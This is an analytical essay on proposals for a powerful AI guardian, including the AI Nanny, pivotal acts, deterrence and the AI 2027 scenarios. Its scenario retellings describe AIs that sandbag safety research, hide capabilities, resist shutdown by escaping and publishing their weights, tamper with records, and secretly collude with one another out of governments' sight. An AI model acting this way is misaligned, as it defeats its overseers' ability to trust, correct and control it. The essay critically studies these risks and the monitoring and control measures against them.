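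Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raise a more basic objection, according to *Nanny AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Their 2012 chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, suggests that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI. If so, building a Nanny would save very little work, and anyone able to build one could build something better.

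Goertzel's list tends to support them. The Nanny must avoid actions that most people would oppose if they knew about them, so it has to predict humanity's considered wishes, which is a large part of what Yudkowsky's 2004 plan requires. It must also keep an open mind about its goals, and for that it has to understand what its makers meant as well as what they wrote.

Goertzel disagrees because he thinks the main difficulty is keeping a Friendly AI's goals intact while it repeatedly rewrites itself into something vastly more intelligent. He calls the problems this raises very thorny, and the Nanny mostly avoids them by staying at roughly its initial intelligence. He finds it wholly implausible that the Nanny could be harder to build than a Friendly AI, and compares building it to the Manhattan Project, as very difficult but achievable with known methods.

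Yudkowsky's 2004 paper ranks the problems the other way round. He describes keeping a well-specified goal stable through self-modification as relatively straightforward in theory, and specifying a goal that doesn't accidentally wipe out humanity as the hard part. If he is right, fixing the Nanny's intelligence avoids only the easier problem. Goertzel is right that a machine of fixed intelligence is easier to test, and he recommends getting a feel for it before giving it much power. But laboratory tests can't fully show how it would behave once it controlled the world's robots.

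Goertzel defends the Nanny as a lesser evil, though he agrees that it is odious and says that it irritates him. Government is odious too, but he expects that without it armed gangs would impose something worse. He thinks dangerous technology has similarly made a Nanny necessary, and he asks critics to name a realistic alternative that is less odious. The comparison is only partly fair, because people learned to govern themselves by trying many governments and getting rid of the bad ones. They would have only one Nanny and no way to dismiss it for two centuries.

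### Tegmark's gatekeeper, protector god and benevolent dictator

Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would hold off superintelligence forever. This is close to the gatekeeper in Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, although the gatekeeper has no duty to cure diseases or feed anyone. Its only goal is to stop people from building a superintelligence, which makes it easier to specify than the Nanny. It may also be the easiest guardian to live with, since people could govern themselves as they pleased so long as nobody came close to building one. The harm would come mostly in the future. If a disease could be cured only with the help of a superintelligence, people would go on dying of it, and the gatekeeper, which might well know the cure, would have no reason to tell them.

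Tegmark's benevolent dictator would rule openly, using all its abilities to help people flourish, so nobody is poor or ill. In the book, it divides the world into sectors for different tastes, including learning, art, religion and pleasure, and people can move between them. Each sector has its own rules, but some apply everywhere, such as the bans on harming others and on building a rival superintelligence. Everyone wears a bracelet that enforces the rules by monitoring the wearer, and it can sedate or even kill. This guardian gives people the most help and the least say, because they can choose among the lives it offers but cannot replace it.

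The protector god works through small interventions that people take for luck or their own success. To stay hidden, it has to let some preventable suffering happen. Tegmark compares it to the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who knew about many German submarine attacks in advance but could act on only some warnings, because saving every convoy would have revealed that they had broken the code. A hidden guardian might cure one child in fifty of a fatal cancer, since doctors expect the occasional unexplained recovery but would become suspicious if all fifty recovered.

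The codebreakers hid what they knew because their enemy would have changed the code, but the protector god has no such enemy and hides only so that people can feel in charge of their lives. The other 49 children die to preserve that feeling. Religious thinkers have long tried to explain why a good and all-powerful God would permit suffering, and some answer that people need it to be free or to grow. That answer is harder to accept for a machine, because its builders could have designed it to hide less. People's feeling of control is also partly false, since the god has already decided which disasters to allow. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky rejects this kind of comfort and says he wants to steer his own life, not just believe that he does.

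| Guardian | Main goal | When its rule ends | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Prevent coercion | When it judges that something else would be better | Any independent power able to check it |
| AI Nanny | Keep people safe, healthy and supplied | Within 200 years, unless people relaunch it | Privacy, and years of waiting if a good successor is ready early |
| Benevolent dictator | Human flourishing | No date given | Self-government |
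| Gatekeeper | Prevent a second superintelligence | Never | Further technological progress |
| Protector god | Happiness, with a feeling of control | No date given | Lives that open help would have saved |

Only the Nanny has a fixed date for giving up power, which may be the best idea in Goertzel's proposal. A deadline limits the damage a mildly bad guardian can do, although a thoroughly bad one would presumably ignore it.

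### A decisive lead

All these guardians must be stronger than everyone else before they can start work, and someone has to make them that strong. Banks never explains in detail how the Culture's machines first gained so much power or who tried to stop them.

In Yudkowsky's more explicit 2001 account, an AI that could work out how proteins fold would order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory, have another turn it into proteins, and soon have nanotechnology, the ability to build machines on the scale of molecules. It would then presumably become the Sysop, sweep the Earth with tiny robots, and offer everyone a choice between becoming software and staying behind. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of most known proteins, and no such machines have followed. This doesn't refute the whole scenario, because AlphaFold is a specialised program with no plans of its own,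 but the step from solving a scientific problem to controlling matter is evidently bigger than he thought.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a lead in technology and other resources a decisive strategic advantage if it is big enough to let its owner dominate the world completely. Whether the leading project gets one depends on how far ahead it is and how fast AI improves once it nears human level. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the abilities of every project double at the same steady pace. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the runner-up if doubling takes a year, which is hardly enough to dominate the world, but about 67 million times as capable if doubling takes a week.

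A project with such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world, although its few early bombs may not have been enough. Bostrom suggests that human organisations hold back partly because they are unsure of winning, disagree among themselves, and gain less from each further conquest. An AI with a clear goal and no internal factions might have fewer reasons to hold back. A guardian would also have a moral reason to use its advantage, because waiting would give a less scrupulous project time to catch up.

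### Pivotal acts and Critch's objection

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that even if one careful project builds a safe AI, a careless one could build a lethal AI six months or three years later. He concludes that the careful project must use its AI for a pivotal act, a single action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips companies use to train most AI models. He says he doesn't recommend this, and uses it to indicate roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He also doubts that any weak and harmless AI could perform a pivotal act.

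A pivotal act is meant to be easier than permanent rule, since the AI performs one task and can then stop. But if the task were to destroy the world's GPUs, people would want to make more. Somebody would have to destroy the new ones too, or watch the factories, and within a few years the single task could turn into ongoing policing. It would remain a one-off only if the world used the time gained to agree on some other protection.

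The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in the same year, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, that even planning such an act does harm. A laboratory that intends to shut down everyone else's work by force gives others a reason to fear it. Rival companies may hurry, hide their progress and stop sharing safety research, which helps to produce the reckless race that was supposed to justify the plan. Governments may seize or attack the laboratory. Its own staff would also have to trust whoever was going to give the order.

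Goertzel had noticed a cruder version of the problem. When he was asked whether the Nanny's developers might secretly program it to obey them, he replied that anyone who suspected this would probably capture the developers and torture them for the password. He meant this as a deterrent, but outsiders can't be sure whether a secret password exists, so honest developers would be in nearly as much danger. He recommends an open, international and democratic project, which would reduce the suspicion.

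Critch would rather have many institutions bring about the outcome than one laboratory. For example, a project with a very capable AI could use it to demonstrate the danger convincingly, then let governments restrict the hardware. People would be far more likely to accept such restrictions from a lawful authority than from a company with a secret plan.

The usual reply is that lawful authorities may be too slow. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs. If a careful project has only six months or three years, a process that slow is useless. Some agreements are much faster. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricts the gases that damage the ozone layer, in September 1987, a little over two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But the diplomats could build on warnings that chemists had been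 giving about those gases since 1974.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on how long the careful project's lead would last, which nobody knows, and on whether anyone could keep a pivotal act secret. Critch's objection is strongest if rivals are likely to find out, because the plan then causes a conflict before the AI is ready. Even a laboratory that thinks a pivotal act may one day be necessary has good reason to encourage regulation now, because regulation is slow and starting early is the best way to deal with that.

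### Would rival states allow it?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, applies a similar argument to states. If one country seems close to building an AI that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals have reason to fear both that it will succeed and that it will lose control of the AI, which could then kill everyone. So they would sabotage the project before it finished. They might begin with spying and hidden tampering, go on to cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If every major power knows this, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so each has less reason to try. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

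If a government announced that it was building a benevolent guardian for all humanity, its rivals would not be able to tell whether it was lying and building a weapon. Even if they believed the government, they might not want to live under somebody else's idea of benevolence.

Critics doubt that the threat would work this smoothly. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the research organisation RAND question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everybody can see, whereas states would have to sabotage an AI project before the danger is clear, on evidence that may be wrong. They also have not agreed on what counts as a bid for dominance. As a result, they could sabotage a harmless project or let a dangerous one continue.

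Spies would also have to find every serious attempt. If they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting each of five secret projects, the chance of detecting all five would be about 33 per cent. Important advances may come from better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. A damaged project may recover within months, so the saboteur would have to keep attacking. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the kind of war a guardian is supposed to prevent.

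These criticisms show that deterrence might fail, but it would still be dangerous for one country to install a guardian on its own, because rivals who are only moderately good at sabotage could wreck the attempt or start a war over it. If that threat is at all credible, it strengthens the case for Goertzel's other route, in which the most powerful governments build the machine together, somewhat as two rival governments do with a treaty AI in *AI 2027*. They would have less reason to sabotage a guardian they had all helped design. But each would need to be sure that nobody else had added a secret instruction, and inspectors can't yet reliably read the goals of any AI, let alone one smarter than they are.

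## How do AI 2027 and its successors deal with stolen and misaligned AI?

In *AI 2027*, an American superintelligence and a Chinese one jointly design a third AI in July 2028 to police both countries. By then, thieves have stolen one of America's AIs, and each country has built an AI that secretly works against its makers.

### The theft of Agent-2

In January 2027 OpenBrain, the leading American company in the scenario, is training Agent-2, which triples the speed of the company's research on algorithms. The safety team finds that an escaped copy might manage to hack into servers, install itself there and avoid detection, but can't tell from its tests whether the copy would want to. A month later Chinese agents use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy about 4 per cent of the weights from each. An older AI that monitors network traffic raises the alarm, but OpenBrain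 can't recover the stolen weights.

The United States therefore tries to limit the damage. The President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, China's leading AI company, but they do little immediate harm because China has cut its main datacentre off from outside networks. Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. The company closes many of the fast connections out of its datacentres to protect its next model, Agent-3. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate in their notes to the scenario that a similar theft would then take more than three months.

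In AI 2027, OpenBrain's main protection after the theft of Agent-2 is that it soon has a better AI. By August 2027 DeepCent is running Agent-2, but China has only 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, while OpenBrain alone has 20 per cent. DeepCent's AIs make its research 10 times as fast, compared with 25 times for OpenBrain. The theft does limited harm if OpenBrain replaces Agent-2 quickly, but this gives OpenBrain a reason to hurry when it ought to be checking its own AIs more carefully.

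### From Agent-4 to Safer-4

Agent-4 appears in September 2027 and is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed. Training has taught Agent-4 to value success at its tasks and to treat its makers' rules as an annoying constraint, so it plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

In AI 2027, two odd results suggest that Agent-4 is misaligned. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as if they had been using part of their intelligence to do it badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. Neither result is proof, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that a real company would miss such a plot.

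The Oversight Committee, a joint body of company leaders and government officials, then votes 6–4 in both endings. In the "race" ending the majority chooses to keep using Agent-4, and AI kills everyone in 2030, while in the "slowdown" ending the majority chooses to slow down. Two members switching their votes would be enough to change one ending into the other.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, which forces them to write to one another in English. Researchers then isolate frozen copies from different weeks and ask each the same detailed questions about its past work. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so their lies contradict one another. Agent-4 turns out to have largely worked out how to read the inner workings of AIs, and to have hidden this because it needed the method to control its successor. OpenBrain shuts it down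 and goes back to older models.

The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English that people can read, and its trainers avoid rewarding it for reasoning that merely looks good. It is still misaligned, because most of its training is the same as before, but people can see it plotting in time to stop it. The tradeoff is that Safer-1 makes AI research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

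Researchers use Safer-1 to test many training methods, reading its thoughts to see which goals it has learned. By January 2028 this has produced Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned. Safer-3 has a more advanced design that humans can't read but Safer-2 can. In April, Safer-3 produces Safer-4, a superintelligence. From Safer-3 onwards, people rely on the previous AI to judge whether each new one is aligned, so an early mistake could affect every later model. AIs also write most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe, and the human team knows it would discover any misalignment in Safer-4 too late.

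The development of Safer-2 is the most convenient step in the story. Within about three months, a few hundred researchers and their AIs find a training method that gives an AI the goals its makers intended, which nobody knows how to do reliably today. If they had failed, OpenBrain would have had an AI whose reasoning it could read but that it couldn't trust, and a Chinese rival catching up.

The President gains some time by using the Defense Production Act, an American law that gives him emergency powers over industry, to transfer most of the computing power of five rival companies to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent. DeepCent can't slow down without falling further behind. It picks a safety method that sounds good to everyone present and builds DeepCent-2, which only pretends to be aligned.

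### The deal of July 2028

Human diplomats have already failed to agree. In December 2027 they discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. Engineers on both sides think verification could work, but neither government is convinced. In June 2028 the Americans say they can prove that DeepCent-2 is misaligned if China hands over its weights. China suspects a trick and agrees only to run tests that Safer-4 has designed. DeepCent-2 passes, possibly because it sabotaged them.

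The two AIs then settle matters between themselves:

1. DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without telling the Chinese government and admits that it is completely misaligned. It wants to gather computing power and do research forever, and regards China's people as a nuisance. It can easily deny the message. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that it might hide euphemisms in its public writing.
2. The two AIs divide up space. Safer-4 gets most of the resources because its side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. Safer-4 may do more or less what it likes on Earth. For a few per cent more of space, DeepCent-2 will even let it replace the Chinese government.
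3. Neither trusts the other to keep this bargain, so they design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce it. That duty outranks any later order and any attempt to retrain it.
4. They also design chips that can run nothing except Consensus-1. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace under international monitoring. They can start with the most important ones, which makes it costly to cheat even early on.
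5. For the public, the AIs write a decoy treaty that promises peace and gives both countries almost everything they want. The same AI and the same chips enforce the decoy and the real agreement.
6. DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese government only about the decoy. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, and both governments accept.

The White House knows more than anyone except the AIs, but it can't verify much of what it knows. People can't decode DeepCent-2's hidden admission, so they have to take Safer-4's word that it exists. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider having the Americans warn China while attached to a lie detector, but conclude that this would fail because China would distrust an American detector and DeepCent-2 could rig a Chinese one.

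China's government learns the truth around 2030, when its AIs sabotage its attempt to suppress pro-democracy protests. Drones help carry out a bloodless coup, and elections follow. Other countries go through something similar, then join a federal world government that uses the United Nations' name but is obviously controlled by the US.

### What has to be true for Consensus-1 to work

Kokotajlo and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other has a few secret datacentres. They think the deal can still work because AI research depends on computing power. A hidden site with 5 per cent of the original computing power would need about 20 months to match one month's research at full scale. It could never win a race against the large monitored sites as long as those kept advancing.

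But a hidden AI doesn't have to win a race to do terrible harm. In the same scenario, testers tell Safer-3 to describe the most dangerous thing it could do, and it gives a plan to make and release a mirror-life organism, which would be built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules and would probably destroy the biosphere. A small group with a stolen copy of Safer-3 might need only one such plan. Consensus-1 would have to find the group, or at least its laboratory, and having computing power in reserve wouldn't help if it didn't know where to look.

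However, a large majority of chips is enough to deter governments. If Consensus-1 ran on 80 per cent of the AI chips in each country, a president who wanted to attack the other country would first have to defeat Consensus-1 at home, where it would have four times as many chips as he did. The arrangement is clever because neither country has to trust the other's army. But anyone who wanted to correct a mistake in the treaty would also have to overcome an AI with four times as many chips.

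Consensus-1 is deliberately not corrigible, because if the United States could retrain it, the treaty would bind only China and DeepCent-2 would have no reason to sign. Any guardian that enforces a bargain between enemies needs some resistance to change. Ordinary treaties also resist change, but governments can renegotiate them when both sides agree. The scenario describes no way for the American and Chinese peoples to release Consensus-1 from its duty, and they would have trouble asking, since they don't know what the real agreement contains.

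DeepCent-2 also has to keep its word. Once the new chips are in place, Consensus-1 can punish cheating, so the scenario doesn't rely on DeepCent-2's honesty. The danger comes earlier, while the two AIs are writing Consensus-1. Either could insert a hidden flaw, and Safer-4 has to be able to find any that DeepCent-2 inserts. It probably can, since it is the stronger of the two. By the same reasoning, DeepCent-2 ought to worry that Safer-4 will cheat it, and might therefore prefer to fight.

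The race ending also has a Consensus-1. There too the superintelligences propose a jointly designed AI on new chips, and the public believes it will work for the good of America, China and everyone else, but both of its designers are misaligned. For a while it delivers cures for most diseases, remarkable peace and an end to poverty, and trust grows with each week that passes without treachery. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in its way and kills them with biological weapons. Until then, ordinary citizens would have struggled to tell it from the Consensus-1 of the other ending.

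### The Oversight Committee and the surveillance system

In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and as many government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AIs' goals. Every member can read the logs of the other members' conversations with the AIs, which makes it hard for a member to get a superintelligence's help in plotting against the others.

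The arrangement protects committee members from one another much better than it protects the public from the committee. OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 to the public and secretly instructs it to improve people's opinion of AI. By 2029 the government has a superintelligent surveillance system, which it mostly uses against real crime. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that some would call this system dystopian, and that the AI's skill at public relations calms much of the dissent.

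The committee keeps the 2028 election mostly fair by giving both parties equal access to the AIs. Kokotajlo and colleagues find it plausible that members who believe in democracy then force the committee to hand control to Congress, and perhaps eventually to the public, but also that the committee keeps power indefinitely. In the blog post *Introducing AI 2027*, a member of the scenario's team is gloomier. The writer expects that if alignment succeeds, power will by default go to a few dozen technology magnates and officials, too divided to be crushing dictators, and says that this could fairly be called "technofeudalism".

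Consensus-1 can stop the two countries from fighting, but it does nothing to stop this committee from ruling both. As far as the scenario describes, it enforces only the treaty, so it would not intervene in a coup inside the American government unless the coup broke the treaty.

Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that the slowdown ending is a forecast, not a recommendation, and that it makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. They describe it as their best guess at how people might muddle through with luck, hard technical work and virtuous people winning power struggles. They add that OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, seem to be aiming for something like it. In the notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland judge from private conversations that most people at the leading companies don't expect to need a slowdown, because they think their AIs won't be misaligned.

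### If Agent-4 had fought back

In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 doesn't resist being shut down. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a 2026 scenario written with the AI Futures Project, supposes that it resists. It also gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals that are only a month behind. One of them, Elaris Labs, absorbs the other and builds an aligned AI called Elara-3.

Here Agent-4 helps run OpenBrain's security, and when it expects to be shut down, it escapes by letting the next Chinese theft succeed. In China it allies with DeepCent's misaligned model, later called Deep-2. Meanwhile the US government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, but the President orders Agent-4 shut down anyway. DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 too, but by then Agent-4 has sent others to cryptocurrency-mining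 farms and small cloud providers around the world.

A few hidden copies have little computing power, so Agent-4 looks for governments to host it. On 5 November 2027 it publishes its weights on every site it can reach. It then writes to leaders in several dozen countries, claiming that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. The United States threatens sanctions against any host and offers to share 15 per cent of its AI computing power with countries that let inspectors search their datacentres for Agent-4. More than a dozen countries refuse, including Russia, India and Brazil. Agent-4 gains control of weapons in some of its host countries and helps terrorist groups make viruses.

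Even so, the two misaligned AIs estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world. After an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris datacentre fails to start a wider war, they offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-2 gets 50 per cent of space and Agent-4 gets 25 per cent. Elara-3 gets Earth, plus the remaining 25 per cent of space on behalf of America and its allies. A new Consensus-1 will enforce the deal. As before, the White House knows about the division of space, while the other governments hear only about an arms-control treaty.

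The misaligned AIs get far more than their strength would justify because Elara-3, unlike them, cares how many people a war would kill. If the 10 per cent estimate is right, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of keeping everything by fighting, which averages out to 90 per cent of space, compared with 25 per cent under the deal. Most people would still take the deal, since they care much more about avoiding war and extinction than about distant galaxies. But a guardian with good values is therefore easier to blackmail than one without them, and any rogue AI that understood this would have a reason to collect weapons.

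Enforcement is also much more disruptive than in *AI 2027*. Making enough of the special chips takes most of a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model. They also watch closely for hidden datacentres and biological laboratories. Once tamper-resistant devices on the servers let inspectors confirm that nobody is breaking the training ban, governments allow fast connections again and gradually reopen the datacentres. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban.

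| Ending | Designers of Consensus-1 | What misaligned AIs get | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Two misaligned AIs | Everything | It kills them in 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | An aligned AI and a misaligned one | A minority of space | Prosperity under American control |
| 2026 competition scenario | An aligned AI and two misaligned ones | Three-quarters of space | Prosperity, with a quarter of space |

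The return of Consensus-1 is only weak evidence that competing superintelligences would build something like it. The idea has some logic, because rivals who can't trust each other gain from an enforcer stronger than either. But the scenario's writer took it from *AI 2027* after other endings ran into problems, and admits that a lack of imagination may explain the resemblance. The writer also considers it plausible that the deal would collapse into a world war, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that one was easier to work out.

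### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which governments make the peace, rather than machines as in two earlier scenarios. The project calls it the "least bad plan" it currently knows of. *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a forum discussion, lists six authors, including Kokotajlo and Lifland.

The American and Chinese ban on runaway intelligence explosions delays superintelligence for ten years. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the plan, say that the world spends this time solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. Reversibility is where the plan differs most sharply from Consensus-1, because a government that makes a mistake in a slowdown can change its policy the following year, while nobody can retrain Consensus-1.

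People don't give up much wealth in the meantime. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote from the scenario, which appears to mean that the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months, despite severe limits on AI progress and robot production. If the estimate is anywhere near right, impatience for new medicines and higher incomes is a weaker argument against delay than it seems, though such fast growth would also strain any system of inspection.

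Plan A depends on unusually good government. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, America has extra foresight and makes only good choices in the scenario, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when that serves their interests. The post recommends using the result as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a ban on datacentres or a job-training programme, voters can ask whether it leads to an outcome at least as good as Plan A. This seems a sensible use for a best case, but the scenario doesn't show how the plan would cope with an American government that made ordinary mistakes.

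Another reader, commenting under the announcement, doubts that politicians would go along with the plan. The reader argues that it assumes leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's worldview by 2028, whereas most politicians don't connect AI with China at all. The reader also finds it odd that Washington never takes over the AI companies, since voters dislike them and the Defense Production Act provides a way to do it. This is a fair point, especially as the President in *AI 2027* uses the same law to merge the companies.

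Large datacentres are hard to hide because they need enormous amounts of electricity and equipment, but some critics worry that somebody might get round the agreement by discovering an algorithm so efficient that a small datacentre would be enough. There may be plenty of room for improvement, since Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that even Agent-4 needs about 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain to learn the same skills. If the computation needed to train a given AI halved every year, then after ten years a site about a thousandth of the original size could train it.

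In *AI 2027*, researchers discover better algorithms by running large experiments, so a shortage of computing power slows their discoveries. Agent-4's 300,000 copies get through a year's thinking every week or so, yet speed up progress only about 50-fold because they spend much of their time waiting for experiments. On this view, a small secret laboratory is unlikely to find the crucial algorithm first, and a slowdown in the large datacentres would also slow the yearly halving.

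This is persuasive about discovery but less so about copying, because a small laboratory could use an efficient algorithm that a large one had found. One defender of Plan A says that it mainly restricts what people do with giant clusters and requires research ideas to be public. Openness would help inspectors anticipate a dangerous method, but it would also give the method to anyone with a hidden datacentre. Secrecy might not work much better. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal a frontier model's weights only once, but they have probably been stealing OpenBrain's algorithms for years, because algorithms are far easier to steal and the theft is much harder to detect.

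## How reliable would a guardian have to be, and would several be safer than one?

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* deal mostly with how a guardian, or a treaty serving the same purpose, might come to exist. Once in place, it would have to keep working for a very long time. It could fail by missing a threat, striking people who were doing nothing dangerous, or becoming a threat itself. The human immune system can fail in the same ways. It misses some infections, it attacks healthy tissue in autoimmune diseases, and its own cells can become cancerous, as in lymphoma.

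Nobody knows how often a real guardian would fail in any of these ways, so the probabilities in the calculations below are illustrative and serve mainly to show which assumptions matter most.

### Missed threats and wrongful interventions

Suppose people start a billion projects a year that could conceivably hide something dangerous, such as AI training runs, orders for custom DNA and new factories. One in ten million really is dangerous. The guardian catches 99.9 per cent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags one harmless project in 10,000. Its yearly record then looks like this:

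- Dangerous projects: 1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100
- Threats missed: 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, or one every ten years
- Harmless projects flagged: about 1,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100,000
- Wrongful interventions for each right one: 100,000 ÷ 99.9, or about 1,000

There are ten million harmless projects for every dangerous one, so a guardian that is wrong about one harmless project in 10,000 would intervene against about 1,000 harmless projects for every dangerous one. To be right even half the time when it intervenes, it would have to be wrong about only one harmless project in about ten million.

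The guardian would flag about 274 harmless projects a day worldwide. Whether people could live with that depends on what happens after each flag. If an inspector paid a polite visit, most people would never notice. But if the guardian destroyed a laboratory each time, it would do more damage than many of the threats it was looking for.

Missing one threat every ten years may also be too often. If each missed threat had a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation, civilisation would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, the guardian would have to catch 99.999 per cent of threats.

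The obvious remedy for false alarms is to add a second, equally accurate check. Its effect depends on whether the guardian acts only when both checks raise the alarm or when either does.

| Rule for intervening | Threats missed | Wrongful interventions a year | Wrongful for each right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | One every 10 years | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Both checks agree, independent errors | One every 5 years | 10 | 0.1 |
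| Both checks agree, some shared errors | One every 5 years | 1,010 | 10 |
| Either check is enough | One every 10,000 years | 200,000 | 2,000 |

Requiring both checks to agree means far fewer wrongful interventions against innocent people, but one more missed threat every ten years. These figures assume that the checks make their mistakes independently. But some innocent activities, such as a vaccine laboratory growing a dangerous virus, would look suspicious to almost any checker. The third row shows what happens if 1 per cent of the first check's false alarms are hard cases like this, which always fool the second check too. Wrongful interventions are then about 100 times as common as with independent checks.

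A second check also takes time. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, point out that automated systems sometimes do harm before a human supervisor can react, citing the rapid automated trading that contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a more recent example. On 20 September 2026, an AI that OpenAI was training offline got round a restriction and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system worked quite well, raising the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. A guardian could reduce this problem by freezing a suspicious project at once and completing the second check before doing anything it couldn't undo.

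It would also be hard to find out whether a guardian catches 99.9 per cent of threats. Nobody learns about a missed threat until it does damage, and perhaps not even then. To be 95 per cent confident of that success rate, testers would need to see the guardian catch about 3,000 threats in a row. At 100 real threats a year, this would take 30 years. Testers could stage fake threats instead, but the guardian might learn to recognise the fakes, and real criminals would keep changing their methods.

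### Can good aims survive ten generations?

A guardian that turns on the people it protects is worse than an ordinary threat, because it already controls the surveillance and the weapons. If the chance of this were one in 1,000 each year, the cumulative chance would be nearly 10 per cent over a century and about 63 per cent over a thousand years.

A guardian could do harm without becoming hostile. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that a machine programmed to satisfy people's preferences might achieve this by modifying their brains so that they wanted whatever was easiest to provide.

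Much of the danger probably lies in replacing one guardian with the next. A guardian that never improved would eventually meet a threat stronger than itself, so someone, quite possibly the guardian, would have to build a successor. If each handover preserves the guardian's aims with probability 0.95, they survive ten handovers with probability of about 0.60 and twenty with probability of about 0.36. For the aims to survive ten handovers with probability 0.95, each handover would have to preserve them with probability of about 0.995.

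This calculation assumes that every handover has the same chance of failing, independent of the others, which could be too pessimistic. If every generation uses the same method to pass on its aims, a method that works once will probably work again. In the extreme case, the method either always works or never does. If there is a 5 per cent chance that it never does, the aims have a 95 per cent chance of lasting through all ten generations.

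It could also be too optimistic. A guardian whose aims have shifted slightly will judge its successor by the shifted aims, so small errors may add up. Each new AI may also be harder for the previous one to understand. If the chance of failure starts at 1 per cent and doubles at every handover, then after six handovers the original aims are more likely to have been lost than kept.

Repairing bad guardians could help a great deal. Suppose a good generation still has a 0.95 chance of producing a good successor, but overseers also have a 0.5 chance of correcting a bad generation at the next handover. Over many generations, the chance that any given one is good then settles at about 0.91. People would still have to survive a bad guardian in about one generation out of eleven.

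The 0.5 chance of repair is the doubtful number, because a guardian with bad aims has a reason to prevent repair, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027* when it tries to make its successor loyal to itself. Somebody outside the guardian's control would need to notice the fault, know the original aims, and have the power to restore them. If the guardian controlled every computer that people could use for this work, the chance of repair might be close to zero.

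Some of the evidence on the technical side is encouraging. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the most advanced models already help develop their successors. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that reduced faults such as flattery and political bias in language models with very little human help. A summary on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A guardian would face much the same problem whenever it built something more capable than itself.

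The broadest result came in August 2026, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. Automated researchers worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including deception, and significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving the models' general abilities. Their best fixes also worked on a test they hadn't used, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones they had worked on. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the safety gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers.

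This supports the idea that one generation of AI could repair another, at least when somebody has already identified the fault. The study also appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but public tests could already measure all ten faults, so the narrower title is more accurate. A guardian's worst fault might be one that nobody had thought to test for, or one that it hid during tests. The difference in size also matters, because ten successive generations, each 4.7 times as large as the last, would end with a model about five million times as large as the first.

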